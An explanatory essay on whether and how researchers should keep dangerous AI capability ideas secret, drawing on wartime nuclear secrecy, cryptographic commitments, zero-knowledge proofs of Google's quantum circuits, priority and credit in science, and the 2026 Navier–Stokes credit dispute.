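In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite from the manufacturer Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany gave up on graphite and tried to build its reactor with heavy water, which it could never get enough of. If Bothe had known Fermi's measurement, he might have realised that something was wrong. Weart thought that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

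Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, dispute the usual story that Bothe's mistake cost Germany its reactor. Bothe had placed a source of neutrons inside a ball of graphite and measured how far they spread. He then calculated absorption with the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ is how readily carbon scatters neutrons, and L is the distance they spread. Bothe used 4 for σₛ, but the modern value is 4.93. Since σₛ is on the bottom of the fraction, his answer came out about 20% too high. The Americans used nearly the same wrong value and made a similar error. Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime results, in millibarns, where a higher figure means that the material absorbs more neutrons.

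| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary graphite, US | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Best graphite, US | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 | 0 |

The German graphite really was worse, mostly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. Bothe had been told that a test had found no boron in graphite, so he attributed the absorption to the carbon itself. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months later, but Bothe apparently never heard of it directly.

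Heating graphite to a higher temperature removes many impurities but not boron, so a manufacturer has to start with a raw material low in boron. The Americans found an unusually pure coke, a residue of oil refining, in Pennsylvania. Siemens had also used American coke until imports stopped in January 1940, a few months before Fermi made the measurement that Szilard wanted to hide. According to a research summary in EPJ H, *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and only the discovery of the Pennsylvanian coke later that year made graphite practical.

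The American number would still have been useful to Bothe, because it would have given him reason to suspect his sample, and Hanle's result would have confirmed that suspicion. But Germany would then have had to find tonnes of low-boron coke in wartime, and a reactor would have been only one step towards a bomb. Ord estimates that at its peak the American project employed a thousandth of the country's population, a commitment Germany never came near. The secrecy probably deprived Germany of a useful clue, but it probably did not decide whether Germany got a bomb.

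The secrecy also misled allies. The French team was committed to heavy water when it escaped to England, and the British followed its lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thought Fermi's figure could have led them to a different approach too.

### Number of holders and cost of copying

Szilard's 1939 plan needed the consent of laboratories in four countries, and it failed when one refused. In 1940 the important new results were nearly all American, and almost every important American physics paper went through one editor. Breit also wrote as a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of its committee, while Szilard had no job. AI research has no comparable editor, and Leahy and the Brown students needed nobody's permission to put a model online.

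Copying was also much harder in physics. In 1939 Szilard had to borrow $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and only a few laboratories had the equipment and skill to do the experiment. Repeating the graphite work properly required a material that even the best German manufacturer couldn't supply. A rival could copy GPT-2 with a published method, text from the web and free computing time from a cloud provider. These differences mostly explain why a working GPT-2 was public within six months, while the graphite measurement stayed secret during the years when it might have helped Germany.

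An idea for making AI more capable could resemble either case. A change to a standard training recipe that needs little compute would be about as easy to copy as GPT-2, while fewer groups could copy an idea that works only at very large scale.

### Silence as a clue

Szilard himself tried to infer what other researchers were keeping secret. In early 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard assumed that they must be about fission. Joliot's group was indeed working on fission by then, but Weart doubts that the telegram referred to that work.

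The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made the most famous inference of this kind. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and they reported it in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov searched foreign journals in a university library for responses from other physicists and found none. The leading American and British researchers seemed to have stopped publishing on fission, and he concluded that they were secretly building a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

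The Soviet programme had lost its priority after the German invasion in 1941, and Ord dates its serious revival, with about 20 scientists, to 1943. It is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter contributed, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British project since 1941. But his reasoning was sound, and he needed only a library to reach his conclusion.

Withheld research is easier to detect when many laboratories stop publishing at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 laboratories work on a subject and each has an 80% chance of publishing something about it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is about one in 100 trillion, compared with one in five for a single laboratory. The real laboratories might all have moved to radar or other war work, so Flyorov could have been wrong, but he had good reason to be suspicious. Breit's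 committee did let harmless papers through, which might have disguised the gap if there had been enough of them.

A large AI company that has published regularly on a subject and suddenly stops may give its rivals a similar clue. An independent researcher with few publications gives away almost nothing by staying silent, because nobody expects to hear from them. They give a clue only when they mention having a secret. In his announcement, for example, Leahy revealed that an undergraduate could train a model of GPT-2's size in a week on borrowed computers. That information was probably more useful to anyone thinking of making a copy than the model he withheld.

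## How outsiders can check a claim to hold a dangerous idea

In 2022, LessWrong users discussed how much an outsider should believe a researcher who claims to have a dangerous secret, and what the outsider should do about it. They were commenting on an edited chat about Yudkowsky and Soares. A participant in the chat complained that the two kept their insights secret because of the danger, so nobody could check their work and it looked "like a lot of nothing from the outside".

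A reader argued that if some ideas really are dangerous to spread, somebody has to pay people to work on them in private, but those people can then lie about their insights without getting caught. The reader suggested treating them as "sorcerers" with something like academic tenure. Funders would support them on the strength of their public work, and nobody would follow their instructions when the reasons were secret. The reader thought Yudkowsky had more or less received this kind of tenure already.

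The reply raised no objection to tenure but expressed much more doubt about the secrets. Many people in AI say they have such secrets, and many of them have fairly impressive records. Without other evidence, outsiders should therefore put the chance that a particular researcher's secrets are likely to produce AGI at about zero. The reply suggested that a researcher could provide evidence without making the idea public by demonstrating what it can do, showing it to someone who will keep it private, or doing public work that is impressive in the same way.

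These positions are more compatible than they seem. A foundation that makes a hundred grants can accept that most will fail, so it can sensibly back a person whose secret is probably worthless, but someone who gives up a career because of a hint needs much better odds.

### How much a test should change the odds

Suppose an outsider starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a claim of this kind is true. That is much lower than the 5% suggested earlier for an untested idea from a knowledgeable person, because bringing AGI close is a much bigger claim than bringing a large gain. Now suppose there is a test that 90% of true claims pass and only 5% of false ones do. Here is what happens to 100,000 such claims, if each further test is independent of the ones before:

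| | True claims left | False claims left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one test | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| After two tests | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| After three tests | 73 | 12 | 85% |

Each pass multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 5, or 18, but a single pass still leaves the claim very probably false.

The second test helps this much only if it can catch mistakes that the first one missed. Suppose both tests compare the idea with the same badly tuned baseline, and half of the false claims that passed the first test also pass the second. The share of true claims then rises to only about 3%. If two people repeat the holder's experiment with the holder's settings, their results provide little more evidence than a single test.

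A single test could raise the probability that the claim is true from 1 in 1,000 to even odds only if it passed fewer than 1 in 1,100 false claims, and few tests of an AI idea are that reliable.

### Commitments

A holder can prove that they wrote something down by a certain date without revealing it. They publish a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the text calculated with a standard algorithm such as SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and even the smallest change to the text gives a completely different result. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

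To commit to an idea, the holder would:

1. Write a note, M, that describes the idea exactly.
2. Generate a long random string, R, called a salt.
3. Calculate C = SHA-256(R followed by M).
4. Publish C somewhere that other people will date and copy, and keep R and M safe.
5. Publish R and M when the secrecy ends, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the answer with C.

The salt prevents guessing. Without it, if the note were one of a million plausible sentences about training language models, a computer could fingerprint all of them in under a second and see which one matched. With a random 128-bit salt, the computer would also have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts, which would take around ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

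A commitment fixes the date and the words, but it doesn't show that the idea works or that its holder was the first to have it. The holder may have copied it from a colleague. A vague note, such as "better use of reinforcement learning", will match something published in almost any year. A useful note would include enough detail to run the experiment and a prediction of the size of the expected gain. Random Developer's stored predictions would be more convincing with a published fingerprint from 2025, because readers could then be sure that nobody had edited them since.

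A researcher can also easily cheat by committing to many ideas and revealing only the best one. Someone with 20 independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, has a 64% chance that at least one will. If they publish 20 fingerprints under different names and reveal only the idea that worked, they will seem to have unusual foresight.

One remedy is to stop researchers from choosing which claims to reveal. The LessWrong post *sealed predictions a solution* describes a service that fingerprints each claim with SHA-256 and a random value, then reveals the text at a preset time. This works well for forecasts but badly for dangerous ideas, which may still be dangerous when they are revealed. The service also stores an encrypted copy of each claim, so the researcher has to trust whoever controls the keys.

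Another remedy is to keep every commitment public, including the failures. Anthropic (2026) does this for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. On 2 November its ledger listed 7,349 fingerprints. At first each entry shows only a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once the software's maintainers have received a report, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays on the list with a label, so readers can count the withdrawals.

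The ledger's dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the fingerprint. A lone researcher who wants strangers to believe a date should post the fingerprint somewhere that other people control the timestamp.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows directly that something works, and a good one leaves the holder little room to choose the conditions. The holder first freezes the system. A tester then writes new problems, sends them, and compares the answers with those of the best public system. If the secret system solves 60 out of 100 problems and the public one solves 50, luck could easily explain the difference, but the same percentages on 1,000 problems would be unlikely to be due to luck.

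A tester who gives the idea's holder problems to solve sees only the answers, and the holder might be passing the problems to a larger commercial model or a clever friend. The tester can rule this out by running the system on a machine with no internet connection, but the holder would have to hand over the system.

Many capability insights reduce the computing needed to train a model, but a finished model doesn't show how much computing was used. A tester could therefore lend the holder a machine with a fixed amount of computing time and measure the model the holder trains on it. But the machine's owner could copy the code, unless both sides trusted some arrangement to prevent it. The test would also cover only a small model, and gains in small models often shrink in large ones.

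A successful demonstration shows other people what is possible and roughly where to look, as o1 did for OpenAI's competitors. A more impressive demonstration will therefore convince more people that the holder's claim is true, but it will also lead more people to search for the idea. Showing the demonstration privately to one tester avoids most of this risk, but that tester is then close to being a trusted reviewer.

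### Trusted reviewers

A reviewer who reads the idea can answer questions that a demonstration leaves open, such as whether the baseline was fair, whether someone has already published the idea, and whether it is likely to work in larger models. The reviewer can then tell the public how likely they think the idea is to be right, without giving any details.

The people best able to judge an idea about training large models often work for companies that train them. Outside reviewers are safer, but know less about what those companies have already tried in private. Either could leak the idea, deliberately or in a careless conversation.

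The risk can still be worth taking. The confident holder in the earlier example expected publication to bring AI forward by about 210 days. If a reviewer has a 2% chance of leaking the idea to everyone, then by the holder's own estimate, asking for a review would bring AI forward by an average of about four days. In return, the holder might learn that the idea is worthless. A holder who thinks one leak would kill everyone may still refuse, but should be especially keen to know whether the idea works.

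Outsiders also need to know how the holder chose the reviewer. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of approving a bad idea, someone who quietly asks ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. Naming the reviewer in advance and agreeing to publish the verdict, whatever it is, would prevent this.

Anthropic's flaw-finding programme is also an example of funded outside review. Six security firms reproduce and assess the flaws. Anthropic reports that the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2%. That was only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, because checking by people is the slow part. The programme gives priority to serious flaws, so the confirmation rate may not hold for the rest. No similar group reviews secret ideas about AI, and a bad training method takes much longer to expose than a bug that doesn't crash the program.

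### Comparable public work

A claim to hold a dangerous idea is more credible when it comes from a researcher with a strong public record. Keller Jordan published the optimizer Muon, which developers of leading models adopted. If Jordan now hinted at having a better one, it would be reasonable to take the hint seriously.

If a researcher's track record raises the initial chance in the arithmetic above from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, one passed test brings the chance to 27% instead of 1.8%. But the track record has to be in the right subject. MIRI's published results are good evidence that its researchers could do original mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they knew how to build AGI.

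Public work meant to support a claim to hold a secret idea can also reveal the idea, because researchers tend to reuse their own methods. This happened to a team at Google in 2026.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else, but nobody has built one. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would need far fewer resources than earlier published designs suggested, and that some kinds of machine could finish it about nine minutes after a target's public key appeared. They published these estimates but withheld the circuits, the lists of quantum operations that carry out the attack.

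The team had previously published such work in full. This time Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, met resistance from people who feared the details would help attackers more than defenders. But Babbush and colleagues also worried about giving a frightening but unsupported estimate, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and a baseless scare could do real damage. They compromised on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

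A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green. Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, without saying which is which. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The friend ends up convinced but still can't tell which ball is red.

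Google's proof dealt with one step of the attack, the addition of two points on a curve, which accounts for most of the cost. An attacker would repeat it 28 times. The proof worked like this:

1. Google wrote a program that simulates this kind of circuit on an ordinary computer.
2. The program took the secret circuit, published its SHA-256 fingerprint as a commitment, and used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test questions.
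3. It ran the circuit on every question, checked the answers, and counted the operations and the qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits.
4. Separate software turned the record of this run into a short proof that the program had really run and that the circuit had passed within the stated limits.

The test questions came from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers more than 1% of the time would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of answering all 9,024 correctly, which is less than one in 10³⁹. An occasional error doesn't matter, since the attack would still usually succeed.

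Babbush and Neven (2026) said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had engaged with the US government before publishing, and they urged other research teams to use the same method. Within about two weeks, someone forged a better result.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two mistakes the security company found in Google's program. The program didn't check that each operation in the circuit had a valid code, so the company could use invalid codes to carry out demanding operations without adding to the count. It also didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits, which let the company erase information in a way that no quantum circuit can. Google's original checking code accepted the company's fake circuit, which appeared to use none of the most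 demanding operations, called Toffoli gates, but really used almost six million.

Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims still stood. But anyone who trusted the proof in the first two weeks was relying on a faulty program. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. It could find the faults only because Google had published the program and good instructions. If a lone researcher writes a private checker and announces that an idea has passed, nobody else can look for faults in the checker.

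### How long Google's secret lasted

Two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits that need similar resources to Google's, along with the code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulated him and explained that Google's team had half expected it. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a more compact way to multiply on a quantum computer, in a paper about a different algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points on a curve, so anyone who read the earlier papers could work out the main idea.

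*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to design the circuit with the lowest score, calculated by multiplying the number of qubits by the average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best entry scored about 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion. The contest task was slightly easier than a real attack, so the organisers also built an adapted version that could perform the full task.

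| Circuit | Published in 2026 | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, version with fewest qubits | March, proof only | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Trail of Bits, forgery | April | 1,164 | 0 reported |
| Schrottenloher | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted version | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The genuine circuits differ in how they count costs and in what they assume, so small gaps between them mean little.

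Gidney says the contest resulted directly from Google's paper, and gives three reasons why zero-knowledge proofs are bad at protecting research secrets. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, as when the student George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. And violent people can learn from the proof whom to threaten. Gidney had enjoyed the experiment, but decided, "We should just publish openly".

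His account suggests how much the announcement mattered. Gidney found the improvement about ten months before Google announced it, and nobody published a match in that time, but somebody did two months after the announcement. However, the multiplication method had been in print for only the last four of those ten months, so the lack of a match in the first six is weak evidence that the circuits were hard to find. If Google had said nothing, the secret would probably have lasted more than another two months, but a single case can't show how much longer.

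For someone with a secret AI idea, Gidney's first two reasons are enough to make a public proof look unwise. Far more people work on AI than on quantum attacks, and a convincing proof would lead many of them to search for the idea. An unsupported hint like Random Developer's is safer because hardly anyone believes it.

### Proofs about AI models

Google's claim was unusually well suited to a proof because the circuit's value lay in a few numbers that an ordinary computer could count. Researchers can now prove some things about language models as well. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't train the model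 on them.

Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens (word fragments), and checking it takes less than half a second. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof takes 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up results from tests of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete system would probably be slower, though a small company could still afford to run it.

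The proof shows how well a model performs, but not how it was trained. Suppose a holder claims to have halved the cost of training. They could prove that their model gets a certain score, but an ordinary model with twice the training might get the same score, and the proof wouldn't distinguish the two. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, so an idea for a new architecture wouldn't stay hidden.

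To prove the saving, the holder would have to prove the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls this substantially harder than proving a model's output, because training is long, each step depends on the earlier ones, randomness is often involved, and far more calculation is needed. A system called Kaizen can do it for small networks. Liang and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the network is less than a hundredth the size of the small language models above.

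Even faster proofs couldn't establish that the baseline was fair. A flawless proof could show that a new optimizer reached a given score in half as many steps as AdamW did in the holder's experiment, but not that the holder had tuned AdamW properly. Several optimizers gained false reputations because they were compared with badly tuned baselines. Someone who knows the field has to judge the comparison, so for most capability insights a private review is a better and much cheaper check than a zero-knowledge proof.

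### Whether silence made a difference

These methods can provide evidence that an idea is right. A good reviewer can also say whether it seems new, though only someone who knew every large developer's private work could be sure. But the methods don't test the claim that matters most to a person who withholds an idea for safety, which is that developers would have used it sooner if they had heard of it. Testing that directly would require comparing the same years with and without the idea published, which is impossible.

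Once the idea is public, outsiders can better estimate how much silence delayed developers. Suppose a holder committed to an idea in January 2027, someone else published it in January 2028, and the holder then opened the commitment. Publishing at the start would have given developers the idea at most a year earlier. If developers adopt it within weeks of the 2028 publication, silence may have delayed them by most of that year. If they ignore it until 2030, an announcement in 2027 would probably have changed very little. If a large developer turns out to have been using the idea since 2026, silence did not keep it from that developer.

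Software security has clearer rules about when to end a secret. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer, waits for a fix, and then publishes. Trail of Bits says the usual gap between the fix and full disclosure is 30 days. A capability insight has no equivalent waiting period, because no update can make a cheaper training method safe. The most natural time to open the commitment is when somebody else publishes the idea, since secrecy then protects very little. Steven Byrnes already waits until then to discuss such ideas, and a dated fingerprint would let others confirm how long he had waited.

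One case is weak evidence of how long secret AI ideas stay secret, but a register of many would give the first real figures. It would have to include the ideas that nobody had rediscovered. Suppose holders commit ten ideas on the same day, and three years later other people have published six of them, after 2, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 17 months. Outsiders who saw only the commitments that holders had opened would calculate an average of eight months. But the other four ideas have each lasted three years so far. The ten ideas have stayed secret for a combined 16 years, with six rediscoveries, so if the rate of rediscovery is constant, the average wait is about 2 years and 8 months, four times as long.

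Wrong ideas would also distort the figures. Nobody will rediscover a method that doesn't work, so its commitment would look like one for a working method that nobody else had found. Holders would need to mark an idea as failed once they learned it didn't work, as Anthropic marks its withdrawn entries. They could do so without opening the commitment, in case the failed idea contained something useful. Some holders would never test their ideas, so those entries would stay ambiguous.

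Researchers could measure the remaining term, uptake, with ideas that nobody considers dangerous. They could take a few dozen modest improvements that already work, publish a random half immediately and the other half a year later, and record when developers began to use each one. Researchers would miss much of the uptake because large developers reveal so little about their methods, and a harmless trick may spread differently from a breakthrough. The experiment would still give holders a measured starting point for estimating the effects of publication.

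## Credit, status and money

Someone who keeps an idea secret gives up the credit for finding it, and scientists care a great deal about credit. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that a scientist's only property right in a discovery is other people's recognition that they made it. Under the priority rule, most of that recognition goes to whoever makes the discovery public first. A researcher who finds something in January and publishes in December can lose the credit to someone who finds it in June and publishes in July.

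The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Society gains a lot the first time a discovery is made and very little the second time, so it makes sense to reward the first finder far more than the second. The rule also spreads scientists across different approaches. Suppose 100 people are working on an approach with an 80% chance of success, and ten on a rival with a 20% chance. If everyone on an approach is equally likely to succeed first, a newcomer has a 0.8% chance of winning on the popular approach and a 1.8% chance on the neglected one. The newcomer should therefore pick the neglected one, where an extra person is probably also more useful.

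The rule works against secrecy in two ways. It rewards only researchers who publish, whether or not their results are dangerous, and it leads ambitious researchers to work in the neglected areas where a secret would otherwise last longest.

### What being beaten costs

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose by coming second in structural biology. The field's shared database of protein structures usually hides a new entry for two to six months, until the paper appears, so Hill and Stein could find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before a rival's became public. It was hard to predict which team would win, so the difference in their later outcomes probably came mostly from losing the race rather than from being worse at science.

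Papers from the losing teams received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the combined citations to the winning and losing papers. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Losing also reduced citations to the scientists' later papers, by 20% overall and by 34% for newcomers to the field.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen to a paper they had just submitted.

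| | What scientists expected | What the database showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

This fear makes people hurry. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their findings two months faster than they did for less important proteins, and the work was significantly worse. A researcher in that much of a hurry is unlikely to consider whether a result is dangerous.

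A person who never publishes does worse than a team that comes second, because they get none of the citations. They may also miss out on a job like the one Keller Jordan took at OpenAI soon after publishing Muon. Giving up such rewards is some evidence of sincerity, and its strength depends on how much the person thinks they are giving up. If AI researchers overestimate the penalty for being beaten to publication as much as structural biologists do, their silence is better evidence of sincerity than the actual penalty would suggest.

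How much credit a researcher risks by waiting depends on how soon somebody else will publish. In ordinary research, the chance of being beaten to publication is about 2.5% a year, so a scientist who waits a year loses an average of about 0.5% of the paper's citations. If other people take six months on average to find the same idea, the chance of being beaten within a year is 86%, and the average loss is about 18%. Both averages are too low, because a paper that comes out many months late will do worse than one that is narrowly beaten. Even so, waiting puts the most credit at risk when other people are close behind, which is also when it does least to delay AI.

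Independent researchers have less credit to lose. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, 19 percentage points more than the 46% an obscure laboratory got for beating a well-known one. Winning raised the obscure laboratory's share from 35% to 46%.

### What a hint can earn

People who hint at a secret idea can recover some of the credit they lose by not publishing it. Suppose that publishing a good idea earns 100 points of reputation, publishing a bad one loses 10, and a hint earns 5 either way because nobody can test it. Someone whose idea has, by their own estimate, a 5% chance of being right would lose 4.5 points on average by publishing, so they do better to hint. Publishing is better only if that chance is above about 14%. The numbers are invented, but whenever people gain reputation by hinting and lose it by publishing mistakes, those with the weakest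 ideas have the most to gain from hinting.

How much credit or money people get for hinting at a secret idea depends on who they are. Random Developer, writing under a pseudonym, was met mostly with doubt. MIRI already had a reputation, and its donors kept giving even when they could not see most of its research, though they may have been paying for its public work and its people. According to Taylor, MIRI's leaders also expected their staff to defer to them.

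A person with a secret can also claim an idea after somebody else publishes it. A description as vague as "a single, clever insight" could fit almost any major advance since 2025. The claim may be sincere, because people can easily remember a vague thought as a precise one after reading a good paper on the subject. Readers who hear only about the successes will then overvalue that person's remaining secrets.

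### Anagrams and sealed notes

Scientists claimed priority without disclosing their discoveries long before computers existed. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled line of Latin, which he later unscrambled to announce that Saturn was triple. Its rings looked like two companions through his telescope. Johannes Kepler had meanwhile rearranged almost the same letters into a greeting to the twin children of Mars, and mistakenly concluded that Galileo had found the planet's two moons, which nobody saw until 1877.

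As Kepler's mistake shows, an anagram is weak proof, because the same letters can fit several sentences and a dishonest author could choose one after learning the facts. Short anagrams are also easy for a computer to solve. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*, which he later explained as *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it. The letters have about 1.2 billion arrangements, which is too many for Hooke's rivals to have tried by hand but not too many for a computer.

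Isaac Newton used a similar code for the central problem of calculus in a 1676 letter meant for Gottfried Leibniz. When Leibniz published his own version of calculus in 1684, the code was evidence that Newton had been working on the subject, but it contained too little detail about his method to prevent a bitter dispute over who had invented it.

The French Academy of Sciences let researchers deposit sealed notes, which it dated and stored unopened. Antoine Lavoisier deposited one in November 1772, reporting that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and had it opened the following year. A sealed note can hold a whole argument, and its author can't change it afterwards. Cryptographic commitments now serve the same purpose without an academy to store the note.

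The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent the French Academy of Sciences a sealed note in February 1940, while serving in the French army. He killed himself that June as German troops closed in. When the Academy opened the note in 2000, mathematicians found that Doeblin had anticipated part of the modern theory of random processes. Kiyosi Itô had developed that theory independently in Japan during the 1940s, so keeping the note sealed did not delay the mathematics for long. The theory is generally known as Itô calculus, but some textbooks now call its main formula the Itô–Doeblin formula, which gives Doeblin some credit 60 years late.

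A researcher who records a dangerous idea in a sealed note or a cryptographic commitment can hope to get some credit for it later, and so gives up less by staying silent. That should make researchers more willing to stay silent, but it also makes their silence slightly weaker evidence of sincerity.

### Companies that sell AI

Publishing a discovery usually benefits an academic but may cost a company's owner money. Suppose a founder owns a fifth of a start-up worth $1 billion, and a tenth of that value depends on rivals not knowing a particular idea. Publishing the idea would cost the founder $20 million. The founder would keep quiet whether or not the idea was dangerous, so outsiders can't judge the founder's concern for safety from the silence.

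In November 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever how AI models could learn as reliably as people do. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions on this, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and this was one of them. He added that it could probably be done, since people already learn this way. He did not say whether he was keeping quiet for safety or for competitive reasons. He has reasons of both kinds, since his company is called Safe Superintelligence and its investors presumably want a return.

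Conjecture was in a similar position on a smaller scale, since much of what its policy kept secret would also be valuable to a company that hopes to sell AI.

Outsiders can judge a company's motives better by whether it uses an idea than by whether it publishes it. A company that hides a training method but trains its own models with it is still speeding up at least one developer. It can answer, as MIRI did in 2013, that careful developers need a lead over careless ones. That may be true, but a company could say the same of any profitable secret. Its claim to be acting for safety would be much easier to believe if it also refused to use the method and lost sales as a result.

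### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Companies that sell AI tools also use them for research, sometimes on the same problems as their customers. In September 2026 this caused two disputes over unpublished work that researchers had shared with an AI company's product. Neither dispute was about an idea that someone had withheld for safety.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on this problem in a private collaboration. In August they proved that such a breakdown can happen in the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They used several AI models, and Buckmaster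 said they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. By 5 September, about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem for a fluid acted on by an outside force. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It thought it unlikely, but said "we cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

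Buckmaster said he had asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions and got no answer to that part of his question. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he wrote in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI then said it was "impossible" for his Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way. That period included the pair's breakthrough in mid-August but not the whole project, which had taken most of a year.

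The mathematics doesn't settle the question. OpenAI also solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force, and its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the method was totally different from the pair's. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of hardly anyone else trying to solve the problem with an outside force. However, OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, including those with a force. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Agents with access to that work could have reached a similar method without seeing anyone's drafts.

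The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author, and asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he never asked to take Alpöge's name off his own work. He says they were discussing a plan for Buckmaster to rewrite OpenAI's proof as lead author, and that it seemed wrong for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck apologised for the career remark. No independent party has checked either account of these private conversations.

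Nobody disputes that a rumour started OpenAI's effort. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and wondered whether its own could. The search cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumour was partly wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. A hint that can be traced to a credible source can therefore set off a large search even if it contains no mathematics and gets the result wrong.

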